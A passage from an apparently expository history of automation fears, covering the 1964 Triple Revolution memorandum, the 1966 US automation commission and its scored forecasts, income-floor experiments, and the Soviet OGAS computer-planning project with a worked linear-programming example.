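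The other two need a threshold. For productivity, the natural reading is growth above the 3.5 percent of 1961 to 1963, and a generous one is growth above the postwar rate of 3 percent. Nonwhite unemployment was just under 11 percent in 1963, so a fall to 8 percent or lower would be substantial on almost any reading.

The covering letter contained a fourth forecast, that without policies like the committee's the nation would fall into "unprecedented economic and social disorder". This forecast is too vague to score, because riots would fit it but could have many causes besides machines.

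### Income as a matter of right

The committee asked for an "unqualified commitment" to give every individual and family an adequate income, whether or not they worked. The payment would replace the existing patchwork of unemployment insurance and relief. The memorandum gave no amount or cost. Theobald's plan, in *Free Men and Free Markets*, would have paid a family of four $3,200 a year, a little under half of average family income. He also proposed paying up to three times as much to middle-class families who suddenly lost their livelihood.

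For the transition, the committee proposed a long list of public programmes:

- training another 100,000 teachers a year;
- at least $2 billion a year of public works, such as dams, ports and recreation centres;
- 700,000 to 1 million low-cost homes a year;
- rapid transit, and public power plants in coal districts;
- taxes that redistribute income, including heavier taxes on excess profits;
- government licensing to control the speed of cybernation.

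The memorandum proposed local, regional and federal planning agencies that would collect people's stated needs into a national inventory, measure the effects of cybernation and steer investment. The signers wanted elected representatives to control these agencies and cited planning in Western Europe as a model.

The committee estimated that each $1 billion of public works would create 150,000 to 200,000 jobs. At that rate, $2 billion would employ 300,000 to 400,000 people, at most 5 percent of the 8 million the committee counted as wanting work. The committee wrote that it would be "deceptive" to present public investment as a route to full employment.

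Theobald and Boggs went further in a footnote, where they argued that machines would fill most of the new conventional jobs as well, and that people would turn to new kinds of "work" and "leisure". They thought the building programmes suited the old economy of scarcity and would do little to prepare for abundance. Their objection is hard to answer on the memorandum's own premises. If construction projects could absorb the unemployed, there was no permanent shortage of jobs, and if machines were about to take over construction too, the projects were a stopgap.

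Elrod instead sees government jobs as the memorandum's main proposal and the guaranteed income as an addition for people who could not work or did not want to, and he blames the press for reversing that emphasis. The memorandum's list of programmes partly supports him. But the signers called the guaranteed income the only policy that could bring the poorest quarter of the nation into the "abundant society", and they made no such claim for public works.

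### The White House and the newspapers

Lee White, a lawyer on Johnson's staff, replied on 6 April. He listed what the president was already doing, including the war on poverty, a committee on defence cuts and a request to Congress for a commission on technological change. He promised the memorandum "thoughtful consideration". The covering letter had already named most of these measures and argued that they would fall short, so the reply was a polite refusal. Congress later created the commission, which reported in 1966.

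The *New York Times* put the memorandum on its front page under the headline "Guaranteed Income Asked for All, Employed or Not". Robert Cunningham, a philosopher writing in the conservative quarterly *Modern Age* about a year later, counted more than 500 newspapers and magazines that had covered it. Many were scornful. The *Chicago Tribune* called its editorial "The More Abundant Hell", and the *New York Herald Tribune* chose "Just Roll Around Heaven All Day". Ferry complained that most readers thought the committee wanted a nation of beer drinkers watching television on government cheques.

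Life magazine (1964) called the plan an "abrupt leap into socialism" but took the worry behind it seriously. It noted that experts could not agree whether machines were adding 4,000 or 40,000 people a week to the unemployed. Those rates equal about 200,000 and 2 million a year, and the gap between them shows how little anyone could measure. Life's own answer was to let workers own the machines. It liked a proposal by Louis Kelso and Mortimer Adler for a public corporation to guarantee bank loans with which workers could buy shares, so that dividends would grow as wages shrank. This proposal addresses the question missing from the committee's argument, which is who gets the machines' income.

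On the left, Monthly Review's *Beyond Automation* (1964) accepted the committee's diagnosis but rejected its trust in planners, arguing that their plans would "be those of the capitalist class". It also opposed creating jobs and, like Theobald and Boggs, favored providing income instead.

### The economists' dispute

Cunningham attacked the word "abundance". He argued that if machines raised average family income from $7,000 to $50,000, people would still want more than they had, so they would still have to choose, and economics would still apply. He also imagined 50 million robots that cost nothing and went straight to work. They would force a "monstrous" reshuffling of jobs, but people would still want other people to do some things, so he saw no reason for permanent unemployment.

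This answers the claim that work will run out, but it leaves out what the remaining work pays. A displaced worker can always find work at some wage, but it may be too low to live on. Cunningham quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning that people who compete with machines, like people who compete with slaves, must accept the terms of slave labor. Cunningham did not expect mass joblessness, but he liked the idea of a cash minimum for the poor. He preferred the economist Milton Friedman's version, a negative income tax that tops up low incomes.

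The sociologist Daniel Bell made the fullest reply in The New York Review of Books in August 1965. He accepted that productivity growth had risen from 2 percent a year before the war to 3 percent after it. But the fastest growth, 5.7 percent, was in agriculture, where surplus workers had left for the cities. In manufacturing, where cybernation was supposed to be taking place, output per hour had risen only 2.5 percent a year. A survey of federal agencies, which were heavy users of computers, found that over three years computers had displaced 1,628 of 1,325,000 employees. No more than 2 percent of those displaced, about 33 people, had lost their jobs.

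Bell and the committee agreed more than they seemed to. The committee thought national output had to grow by $30 billion a year, about 5 percent, to stop unemployment rising. Bell's figure was 4.5 percent. Both assumed that output had to grow as fast as productivity and the labour force combined, but they disagreed about whether the country could achieve this. The committee concluded from years of failure that it was impossible within the existing system. Bell blamed tight policy under President Eisenhower. Growth had slowed from 3.8 percent a year in 1947 to 1957 to 3.1 percent in 1957 to 1962, and he asked whether anyone believed there would still be unemployment if the country fought another war like Korea.

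Donald Michael, whose report had inspired the committee, replied in The New York Review of Books that November. He asked whether the American economy could have full employment without a war, a fair question after the 1930s and 1940s. He argued that national averages would hide the early effects of computers, because the damage would fall on particular workers, and that firms had needed ten years just to learn how to use the machines. But he distanced himself from the committee. He had written that cybernation would "disrupt" the labour market, deliberately choosing that word over "unemploy", and a claim that workers will be displaced is much safer than a claim that they will be left unemployed.

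Others accepted one step of the memorandum's argument and rejected the next. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, a bolder claim than any in the memorandum. Yet in Dissent's *The Automation Bogy* he dismissed the cybernation writers as "criers of alarm". Another letter in The New York Review of Books supported Bell on jobs but predicted that the recent high productivity growth would continue or speed up.

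### King's sermon and Bell's verdict

Martin Luther King preached *Remaining Awake Through a Great Revolution* (King, 1968) at the National Cathedral in Washington on 31 March 1968, four days before his murder. The sermon described "a triple revolution" of automation and cybernation, nuclear weapons and human rights. King did not name the committee, though his colleague Rustin had signed its memorandum. He took from the memorandum the idea that poverty was no longer necessary, but he did not forecast the end of work. He said the country now had the means to end poverty, and the question was whether it had the will. A man without "a job or an income", he told the congregation, had neither life nor liberty. King was about to lead a Poor People's Campaign to the capital, and he complained that nothing had come of the automation commission's recommendations.

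The committee had been much gloomier than King about jobs. It had called promises of work for Black Americans "a cruel and dangerous hoax", less than a year after Rustin organised the March on Washington, which demanded jobs as well as freedom. King still wanted the government to provide either jobs or a guaranteed income.

Bell returned to the subject in *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* (1973), writing that the cybernetic revolution had "quickly proved to be illusory" and that productivity had made no spectacular jumps. He called the fully automated economy, with its endless supply of goods, "a social-science fiction of the early 1960s". Bell had been one of the committee's chief opponents, so he was not a neutral judge. He also noted that by the end of the decade, people who had worried about too much output were worrying that the planet would run out of resources.

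## The 1966 automation commission and what happened to jobs

Congress responded to fear of automation by setting up an inquiry. Senator Jacob Javits of New York proposed a presidential commission in July 1963, eight months before the Triple Revolution memorandum, and other senators followed with their own bills. The historian Andrew McGee, in *Confronting Automation*, writes of an "automation panic" among the press and public in these years. A subcommittee had heard some 26 witnesses before the secretaries of commerce and labour testified in July 1964, according to the hearing record, the Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964). President Johnson signed the law creating the commission in August.

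The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, which wrote *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), had 14 members. Howard Bowen, president of the University of Iowa, chaired it. The others included the economist Robert Solow, Walter Reuther of the United Auto Workers, the civil rights leader Whitney Young and Thomas Watson of IBM. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers because his company sold them. Daniel Bell was also a member, and was already serving when he published his attack on the memorandum in August 1965.

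By the time the commission reported in February 1966, much of the unemployment problem had gone away. The economics blog Conversable Economist gives the unemployment rate as 7.1 percent in May 1961, about 5 percent when Johnson signed the law creating the commission, and 3.8 percent in the month of the report.

### Looking for a break in productivity

The commission's members rejected the view that productivity would soon be so high that paid work would become obsolete. They could not measure technological change directly, but they reasoned that any change large enough to transform the economy would show up in output per hour.

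Output per hour in the private economy grew about 2 percent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and 3.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1965. Outside farming, growth rose from 2 percent to 2.5 percent a year. More than half of the acceleration therefore came from farming, as Bell had already argued in criticizing the memorandum. The commission also noted that the earlier period included the Depression, which probably made the later growth look more remarkable than it was.

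An average can fail to show the effects of a technology in its first few years, as Donald Michael had told Bell. The commission therefore also asked how long inventions take to come into use. Frank Lynn studied 20 major innovations for it and found that the gap between a technical discovery and recognition of its commercial potential had shrunk from 30 years before the First World War to 9 years after the Second. Turning the idea into a product took another 5 years, down from 7, for a postwar total of 14. Edwin Mansfield studied 12 innovations in four industries and also found a lag of about 14 years, followed by 1 to 15 years before half the firms in the industry had copied the pioneer.

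The commission's working estimate was that an innovation took up to 14 years to reach first commercial use and perhaps 5 more to have a large effect on the economy. Lynn's sample averages only six or seven innovations per period, so the shortening of the delay is less certain than its length. But the length mattered more, because if the delay was close to 19 years, any innovation that was going to change the economy by 1975 had to be visible in 1966. Bell had previewed this finding in The New York Review of Books during his exchange with Michael.

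The commission's technology forecast held up well. Computers, jet airliners, integrated circuits and numerically controlled machine tools were all on sale in 1966. The microprocessor arrived in 1971 but had little effect on the wider economy by 1975.

### The arithmetic of unemployment

The commission then set out what has to happen for unemployment to rise. Its rule follows from the definitions in four steps.

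1. Output equals the number of people at work, times the hours each of them works in a year, times output per hour.
2. For small changes, growth rates add. Output growth is roughly the growth in employment, plus the growth in productivity, minus the rate at which hours per worker are falling.
3. If employment grows as fast as the labour force, the unemployment rate stays put. Each percentage point by which employment growth falls short adds about a point to the rate.
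4. Combining these gives

rise in unemployment rate ≈ productivity growth + labour force growth − fall in hours − output growth.

The commission's figures for the 1950s are consistent with the rise in unemployment. Output grew 2.4 percent a year from 1953 to 1960, and the commission calculated that another 0.4 points a year would have kept unemployment from rising. A shortfall of 0.4 points for seven years should add about 2.8 points to the unemployment rate. The actual increase was 2.7 points, from 2.9 percent in 1953 to 5.6 percent at the end of 1960.

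The same calculation for the coming decade was worrying. The commission expected productivity in the whole economy, including government, to grow about 2.8 percent a year and the labour force about 1.9 percent, while hours fell by 0.3 or 0.4 percent. Output would have to grow more than 4 percent a year just to hold unemployment steady, and the commission wrote that output had seldom, if ever, grown faster than 3.5 percent for long. At 3.5 percent growth, unemployment would rise by nearly a point a year, from 4 percent to more than 8 percent in five years.

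So the commission's arithmetic was about as alarming as the memorandum's. They disagreed about whether a government could raise demand quickly enough. The commission pointed out that growth had averaged more than 4.5 percent a year since 1960 and that unemployment had dropped to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965, after tax cuts in 1964. This was only one expansion, but it was persuasive evidence because machines had kept improving throughout.

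An identity is true by definition, so it cannot establish a cause. The commission conceded that the identity's four terms affect one another. For instance, if discouraged people stop looking for work, the labour force grows more slowly and the unemployment rate looks better than it should. The memorandum made the same criticism of the official count.

### "Jobs, not work"

The commission's best-known sentence is that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". Machines, along with changes in taste and trade, largely determine who loses a job, while total demand determines how many people are out of work at any time and for how long.

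The commission pictured the labour market as a queue, with the workers employers find most attractive at the front. Schooling affects a person's place in the queue, but demand decides how far down it employers go. In the boom of 1965, unemployment among workers with eight years of schooling or less fell from 7.6 to 5.9 percent, while the rate for college graduates barely moved, from 1.5 to 1.4 percent. The commission was replying to the theory, which the memorandum had shared, that machines were outpacing the abilities of the less educated. If that were the main trouble, the boom should have left those workers behind. The Harvard Crimson (1966) drew the same lesson that October, but noted that unemployment among Black teenagers had hardly fallen in five years and was still close to 25 percent.

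For the people employers were least likely to hire, the commission proposed public service jobs in places such as hospitals, schools and parks, starting with about 500,000 jobs at a cost of perhaps $2 billion. It estimated that such work could eventually employ 5.3 million people. For those who could not or should not work, it wanted a minimum family income, and it asked Congress to study a negative income tax.

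This was close to the memorandum's guaranteed income, but the reasoning was different. The memorandum's signers wanted to pay everyone because they thought work was vanishing. The commission thought the country had become rich enough to look after people whom the job market did not serve, and wrote that its concern was "economic progress, not fear of technological change". Fewer than a quarter of the 35 million Americans in poverty were receiving any public assistance. The commission's argument did not depend on the memorandum's forecast of automation.

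Reuther and two other union leaders, Joseph Beirne and Albert Hayes, signed the report but complained that it lacked "the tone of urgency" its subject required. Young and Anna Rosenberg Hoffman joined the complaint. They thought the problems could be solved economically and that the obstacles were "essentially political". But Philip Sporn and Patrick Haggerty, both from industry, complained that their colleagues had dwelt on the problems and given technology too little credit.

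The union members had identified a weakness. The commission wrote that if unemployment crept upward in future, public policy would be to blame, not technological change. No unemployment rate could disprove this claim. Testing it requires other evidence, most obviously whether output per hour grew unusually fast, as we would expect if technology were the cause.

### A commission of horses

The economist Wassily Leontief reviewed the report in The New York Review of Books on 15 December 1966 and asked readers to imagine a national commission on horses in 1907. It would have found that the horse population had risen for as long as anyone had counted and that each horse was eating better. Horses' working hours were also falling, from 1,846 a year in 1890 to 1,638 by 1920. Tractors had not yet appeared. The commission would have extended these trends, calculated how much demand had to grow to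 keep every horse employed, and perhaps recommended using more horses in agriculture.

About 20 million horses were at work in 1910. By 1960, the United States had just three million, according to the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*.

Leontief objected to using output per worker as a guide. If tractors replace nine in ten of a farm's horses and the harvest stays the same, output per horse rises tenfold even though most of the horses are no longer needed. He returned to the comparison in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), which was based on testimony to Congress. Extra spending, the commission's remedy, would not have kept the horses working, because farmers with more orders would have bought more tractors. The remedy works for people only while they remain the cheapest way to do some of the extra work.

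He did not expect people to share the horses' fate, because people vote. But he thought the commission had dodged the question of how to divide income between those who work and those who own the machines. He wrote that a horse with stocks and bonds would have prospered long after the draft animals lost their jobs.

The argument is logically sound, and nothing that happened by 1975 could refute it. A forecast based on a trend fails when the trend breaks, even if there was full employment until then. But the fable doesn't give a date either, and it gives no reason to think the break was near in 1966. Employers used horses almost entirely for pulling, which engines could do, while the computers of 1966 could do only a small part of the work employers hired people for.

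Leontief's more immediate objection is less well remembered. If workers and firms respond to higher spending by raising wages and prices, the spending produces inflation instead of jobs. The government's 3.2 percent guideline for wage increases was already failing, he wrote, and the economists around Johnson had no other answer. The commission had mentioned inflation but offered little against it beyond training more skilled workers. By 1975, when the United States had inflation of about 9 percent and unemployment of 8.5 percent, the commission's advice to expand demand had become much harder to follow.

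### The forecasts against the record

The memorandum's signers expected that private industry would not create a significant number of jobs if computers did well in services. They also expected that Black unemployment would not fall substantially and that productivity growth would speed up. Official figures cover the first two predictions directly, though the government's category was "nonwhite", and about nine in ten people in it were Black.

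| Measure | 1963 | 1969 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 5.7% | 3.5% | 8.5% |
| Nonwhite unemployment rate | 10.8% | 6.4% | 13.8% |
| Private payroll jobs | 47.4 million | 58.2 million | 62.3 million |

Private employers added almost 15 million jobs in twelve years. The signers' forecast was conditional on computers taking over the service industries, which had not happened, so the job growth did not strictly disprove it. But anyone who had planned on the forecast would have been badly misled.

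Nonwhite unemployment fell below 8 percent in 1966 and stayed there until 1969, a substantial drop. By 1975 it was higher than when the memorandum appeared, but white unemployment had also more than doubled since 1969, so the rise was mostly part of a general recession. The forecast had no date, so a defender could still call it right in the end.

The productivity forecast failed most clearly. Output per hour in private business grew roughly 2.5 percent a year between 1963 and 1975, below the 3 percent of the earlier postwar years and well below the 3.5 percent that had impressed the signers. It fell in 1974. If machines had been putting people out of work in 1975, output per hour should have been growing quickly. The slump followed a jump in oil prices and a tightening of credit, and productivity growth was slowing.

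The commission did far better in the comparison, though with some luck. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected 1975 employment at the commission's request. *The quality of BLS projections* (Rosenthal, 1999) compares those projections with the actual results. The Bureau projected that employment would grow 33 percent from 1960 to 1975, and it grew 31 percent. Professional and technical jobs grew 73 percent, exactly as projected. Agricultural employment fell 43 percent, compared with a projected fall of 38 percent.

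A check by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1980) shows that the employment projection came close partly by luck, because two errors partly offset each other. The check used a 1967 version of the projections, which put 1975 employment at 87.2 million. (The commission had printed 88.7 million, but that included workers aged 14 and 15, whom the official series later dropped.) Actual employment was 84.8 million, so the projection was only 2.9 percent too high. The forecasters had assumed 3 percent unemployment, but the rate was 8.5 percent. They had also underestimated the labour force, mainly because more women went out to work than they expected. With the right labour force and the same unemployment assumption, the projection would have been 5.9 percent too high.

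The Bureau's projections for single occupations were off by an average of 20.8 percent, which was better than the 26.2 percent error from extending each occupation's past trend in a straight line. The Bureau could check only 76 of 162 occupations because the census had changed its categories. Among the larger groups, it had underestimated the number of clerical workers and unskilled labourers, two kinds of worker whom people in the 1960s expected machines to replace.

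*An evaluation of BLS' projections of 1980 industry employment* (Tschetter, 1984) found that later projections of 1980 employment, made in 1970, 1973 and 1976, were instead all too low, again with offsetting errors in the projected labour force and unemployment.

The commission's one alarming forecast concerned Black workers. It calculated that nonwhite unemployment in 1975 would be more than five times the general rate if nonwhite workers kept the same share of each occupation, and about two and a half times if they kept moving into better jobs at the recent pace. The actual ratio was about 1.6, smaller than either forecast. But the commission had assumed a general rate of 3 percent, so its lower ratio implied nonwhite unemployment of 7.5 percent, far below the actual rate.

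### How much of it was Vietnam

Unemployment reached its low of 3.5 percent during a war, and the memorandum's signers had said that military and space spending was propping up employment. The commission warned that the country must never again show the world wartime prosperity followed by peacetime unemployment.

The war cannot explain the first part of the fall in unemployment, which happened while defence spending dropped from about 9 percent of national output in 1963 to a little over 7 percent in 1965.

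The military buildup helped lower unemployment after 1965. The armed forces grew from about 2.7 million to 3.5 million by 1968, an increase equal to about 1 percent of the labour force, and the unemployment rate leaves out people in uniform. If all 800,000 would otherwise have been jobless, the 1968 rate would have been about 4.5 percent instead of 3.6. Arms factories were also hiring, and nobody knows how many of their workers would have found other work, so a peacetime rate of 5 percent or more is possible.

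The years after the war's peak are a better test of the memorandum's prediction. By 1973 defence took less than 6 percent of output, the smallest share since 1950, and the armed forces had shrunk by more than a million people. Unemployment that year was 4.9 percent, higher than in 1968 but far short of the several-fold increase the signers had predicted if military and space spending stopped taking a tenth of output. Private payrolls had grown by nearly 5 million since 1969. The memorandum's prediction was still wrong, but the war does weaken the commission's case that good fiscal policy alone could push unemployment below 4 percent, because the country managed that only with a draft and rising prices.

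### The people who did not recover

National totals hid some large job losses. Farm output grew only 1.4 percent a year after the war, far more slowly than output per hour on farms, and the number of farmers and farmworkers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. The commission thought those who left farming through education did well. Many others had poor rural schooling and no skills that city employers wanted, and they "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto".

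Black farmworkers were hurt most. The mechanical cotton picker pushed them off the land and into cities while the economy was growing slowly and factories were cutting the semiskilled jobs they might have taken. Even after two years of boom, factories had 700,000 fewer production and maintenance jobs than at the end of the Korean War. The Harvard Crimson pointed out that migration also turned hidden unemployment on poor farms into open unemployment in cities, so part of the rise in urban unemployment figures was joblessness that had gone uncounted on farms.

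Coal mining lost 46 percent of its jobs in the seven years to 1954, and many mining towns had no other employer. Mechanical loaders and cutting machines were partly responsible, and so were oil, gas and the diesel locomotive. In his introduction to the report, Howard Bowen, the commission's chairman, called Appalachia evidence of the nation's "failure to cope." Strong national demand did little for a fifty-year-old miner in a valley whose only pit had closed, and the region stayed poorer than the rest of the country for decades.

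These people had suffered the harm the memorandum described, and technology was a large part of the cause. But there were far fewer of them than the memorandum predicted, and the machines involved were mostly tractors, cotton pickers and coal cutters rather than computers.

### The income floor after 1966

A negative income tax pays a family a guaranteed sum and withdraws part of it as the family earns. Suppose the guarantee is $3,000 and the family loses 50 cents of it for each dollar earned. If the family earns $2,000, it receives $2,000 and has $4,000 in total. The payments stop when earnings reach $6,000. Under the welfare rules of 1966, a family usually lost a dollar of benefits for every dollar it earned. A lower withdrawal rate encourages work but also sends money to families with higher incomes, which is why the commission's cost estimates ranged from $2 billion a year to more than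 $20 billion.

Nobody knew how many people would stop working, so the government ran experiments. Between 1968 and the early 1980s, researchers randomly assigned more than 8,000 low-income families to receive a version of the payment or to be in a comparison group. The experiments took place in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, rural Iowa and North Carolina, Seattle, Denver, and Gary, Indiana.

Recipients worked less, but few stopped working. Averaged over the experiments, husbands cut their hours by the equivalent of about two weeks of full-time work a year, and wives and single mothers by about three. Families knew the payments would end after a few years, so a permanent scheme might have had a different effect. Analysts in Seattle and Denver also reported that the payments raised the divorce rate. Later researchers disputed that result, but by then it had reduced support for the idea in Congress.

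Politicians had acted before the evidence was in. In 1969 President Nixon proposed a Family Assistance Plan, which would have guaranteed a family of four at least $1,600 a year. The House passed it twice, but the Senate never did. Congress instead created a guaranteed minimum income for the aged, blind and disabled in 1972 and an earned income tax credit, which pays only people who work, in 1975. The government did create public jobs, as the commission had recommended. A federal programme employed about 750,000 people at its height in 1978, but Congress ended it a few years later.

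## The Soviet plan for a national computer network (OGAS)

In October 1961 the Soviet Communist Party promised to build communism by 1980, as Sandle describes in *Drafting the Third Party Programme* (2005). People would work as they were able and take what they needed, and the country would overtake the United States in key economic fields on the way. The Georgian party newspaper Zaria Vostoka (1961) called the draft programme the first scientifically grounded, concrete plan for a communist society in human history.

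The party set concrete targets. By 1980, industrial output was to be at least six times its 1960 level, and labour productivity in industry four to four and a half times. The productivity target required growth of 7.2 to 7.8 percent a year for two decades, more than three times the long-run American rate.

The forecast is easy to score because it came with a date and measures like these. The Soviet Union passed the United States in steel, cement and oil by the mid-1970s, but it did not reach abundance. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated Soviet output per head at about 35 percent of the American level in both 1960 and 1980. It grew 1.6 times over those two decades, while the party had promised that real income per head, a slightly different measure, would grow more than 3.5 times. In its 1986 programme, the party wrote that the country had "entered the stage of developed socialism",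 meaning that communism would come later.

In 1961, Soviet officials expected computers to help with planning and management. They had one advantage over the Americans who petitioned President Johnson in 1964, because the Soviet state owned the factories and appointed their directors. In principle, the state could computerise the economy by order, and two men spent much of their careers trying to get it to do so.

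### Kitov and Glushkov

Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer, came across cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, in a secret military library. The subject was then in disgrace. *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (Peters, 2012) quotes a 1954 Soviet dictionary whose editors called it a "reactionary pseudoscience". After Stalin's death Kitov helped rehabilitate it, and he ran the defence ministry's first computing centre.

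In January 1959 Kitov wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposing that the state manage the economy with computers and gradually join them into one national network. A government commission backed the wider use of computers but not the network. That autumn Kitov tried again with a plan for computing centres that would serve both the armed forces and the civilian economy. He presented it to about two dozen people, mostly generals. In his own account, published by the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, they rejected the plan, saying that military and civilian tasks must not mix. He suspected that officials feared for their jobs. The party expelled him, and he lost his post.

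Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, took up the idea in 1962 at the request of Alexei Kosygin, then a deputy premier. He visited more than a thousand mines, factories, railways and offices to see how information moved between them. His design, which became OGAS (the Russian initials of "All-State Automated System"), had about 100 large computer centres in industrial cities, linked to some 20,000 smaller ones in enterprises. Each enterprise would enter its stocks, output and needs. The centres would combine these figures, compute a plan, send targets back to the enterprises, and recompute when something changed.

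Peters told the anthropologist Ilana Gershon that nearly all the Soviet network designs were decentralised pyramids, in which any authorised user could reach any other directly. People often imagine OGAS instead as one giant machine in Moscow. Glushkov also wanted to replace cash with electronic payments, according to the Danny Reviews review of *How Not to Network a Nation*.

### The problem for the computer

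The mathematics for such planning dated from 1939, when Leonid Kantorovich, a Leningrad mathematician, helped a plywood trust divide its wood among its cutting machines. He saw that the same method, linear programming, would work for a whole economy. It finds the best plan when doubling any activity doubles both what it uses and what it produces.

Suppose a planner has 100 tonnes of steel and 70 hours of machine time. A tractor takes 2 tonnes and 1 hour, and a pump takes 1 tonne and 1 hour. The planner values a tractor at 5 points and a pump at 4. With *x* tractors and *y* pumps, the problem is to make

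5*x* + 4*y*

as large as possible, while

2*x* + *y* ≤ 100 (steel)
*x* + *y* ≤ 70 (machine time)

and neither *x* nor *y* is negative. The best plan always lies at a corner of the region that these limits allow. Making only tractors uses up the steel at 50 tractors, worth 250 points. Making only pumps uses up the machine time at 70 pumps, worth 280. At the remaining corner both resources run out together, with 30 tractors and 40 pumps, worth 150 + 160 = 310. That is the best plan.

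With one more tonne of steel, the best plan becomes 31 tractors and 39 pumps, worth 311, so the extra tonne is worth 1 point. One more machine-hour instead gives 29 tractors and 42 pumps, worth 313, so the hour is worth 3 points. These values are called shadow prices. A resource's shadow price is how much the best attainable total rises with one more unit of it. At these prices the whole stock is worth 100 × 1 + 70 × 3 = 310, the same as the original plan.

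A shadow price lets somebody make a good decision without seeing the whole problem. If an engineer proposes a cart that takes 1 tonne and 1 hour and is worth 3.5 points, it isn't worth making, because those resources already earn 4 points elsewhere. Unlike the technocrats' energy charge, a shadow price depends only on scarcity and use. If the example had 200 tonnes of steel, some would be left over and the shadow price of steel would be zero, however much work had gone into smelting it. This was awkward in the Soviet Union, where official economics derived value from labour. Kantorovich finished a book on planning with such prices in 1942 but could not publish it until 1959. He shared the Nobel prize in economics in 1975.

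### Do computers remove the need for markets?

In the 1930s the economists Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins argued that a socialist planner could not in practice set sensible prices, because this would require solving thousands of equations at once. The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered that planners could find the prices by trial and error, raising the price of goods that ran short and lowering the price of goods that piled up.

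Near the end of his life, Lange thought he had a simpler answer. In *The Computer and the Market*, published in 1967, two years after his death, he asked "So what's the trouble?" and said a computer would solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market itself as an old computing device, and a poor one, because its prices swing before they settle, may never settle, and enrich or ruin people while they move. He conceded that some economies might be too complex for any computer, and that planners would still have to check their forecasts against what shoppers bought. For long-term investment he preferred computed shadow prices to market prices, because market prices reflect current conditions, which a big investment changes.

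This answers the argument about equations, but Hayek had made a different one in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He wrote that the planner's data do not exist in one place. A foreman knows that a certain machine stands idle on Thursdays, and a shipper knows of a half-empty boat. Much of this knowledge never reaches a statistical office, and some of it goes out of date before it could. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise without being told why. In the example, Lange had shown how to solve for 30 tractors and 40 pumps, but Hayek was asking how the planner came to know that a tractor takes 2 tonnes.

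Machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data, has revived both positions. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that AI can turn much local know-how into data and process far more of it centrally, which weakens Hayek's reason for leaving decisions with the person on the spot. They write mainly about large firms, but their reasoning also applies to state planning. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde takes the other side in *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He argues that planning is hard because people have reasons to hide or distort what they know, not because of the computation, and that better algorithms do not change those reasons.

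Which side is right depends on where the data come from. A retailer can predict demand from millions of past purchases without asking anyone's opinion, which supports the planners' case. But customers made those purchases with their own money at market prices, so a planner who abolished the market would also abolish the best source of training data.

### October 1970

Glushkov submitted his draft in 1964, and the head of the Central Statistical Administration, which gathered the country's economic figures, attacked it as too complex and too expensive. Officials spent years rewriting it, and by 1970 it was ready for the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. According to the New East Digital Archive, Glushkov had promises of support from the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and from Kosygin, by then premier.

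On 1 October he went to Stalin's former office in the Kremlin to present the plan, according to an excerpt from Peters's book reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Soviet internet* (2016). Both of his patrons were away, and the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, spoke against the plan. According to Peters, Garbuzov did not want a network that would strengthen the Central Statistical Administration, his ministry's rival, and suggested starting with something simpler, like the poultry farms where computers switched on lights and music to make the hens lay. The Politburo let the ministries go on building computer centres but postponed the network meant to connect them. Danny Reviews quotes Peters as writing that OGAS was "neither fully rejected nor approved".

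The Soviet Union therefore got separate systems instead of a national network. A television factory in Lviv had been running a management system from Glushkov's institute since 1967, and a later one, for a radio plant, became the model for nine defence ministries. *How Not to Network a Nation*, Gilbey's (2016) review of Peters's book, notes that local centres and particular industries did gain from linear programming. But each ministry built its own systems, and keeping its own data helped it keep its bargaining position. Glushkov kept sending the leadership memoranda, about one every two months, until 1980, two years before his death.

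Peters blames OGAS's failure on unregulated competition among self-interested institutions. In e-flux's extract from *How Not to Network a Nation*, he contrasts this with ARPANET, the American research network that went online in 1969 with state money and cooperative scientists, and concludes that "the capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists". The reviewer for Furtherfield, an arts organisation, calls the thesis specious and complains that Peters never looks closely at either system. The comparison is lopsided, because ARPANET linked research computers and threatened nobody's budget, whereas OGAS would have let Moscow see what was happening in every factory. Peters's evidence on the ministries holds up without the comparison.

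### Too few computers

Peters also rejects technological backwardness as the explanation, which goes a little too far. In January 1970 the Soviet Union had 5,500 computers, against 62,500 in the United States and 24,000 in Western Europe, according to The Digital Antiquarian's *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017). Glushkov's design called for more than three times as many computer centres as the Soviet Union had computers.

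Soviet computers were also too slow for the arithmetic. Solving *n* equations in *n* unknowns by the standard method takes about two-thirds of *n* cubed operations, and the BESM-6, the best Soviet computer of the time, performed about a million operations a second.

| Equations | Operations | Time on one BESM-6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 670 million | 11 minutes |
| 10,000 | 670 billion | 8 days |
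| 1,000,000 | 670 quadrillion | 21,000 years |

Real planning tables consist mostly of zeros, since making a pump takes no flour, and this cuts the work enormously. Finding the best plan instead of just a consistent one takes more work. Even so, Lange's "less than a second" was far off for a detailed national plan in the 1960s. The largest supercomputers now perform more than 10^18 operations a second and could in principle solve the million-equation case in about a second, so computing speed is no longer an obstacle. Even in the 1960s a priority customer could get around it, and the Soviet armed forces had computer networks for air defence.

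### False reports

More computing power would not have removed the other obstacle, which was that factories could misreport what they needed. In the tractor example, if the factory's director tells the planners that each tractor takes 3 tonnes of steel instead of the true 2, the computer solves the new problem correctly and orders 15 tractors and 55 pumps. The true value of the plan drops from 310 to 295. The director gets 45 tonnes of steel but needs only 30, which leaves 15 to hide or trade, and the factory's target is halved. The computed shadow price of steel is also wrong, at 0.5 instead of 1.

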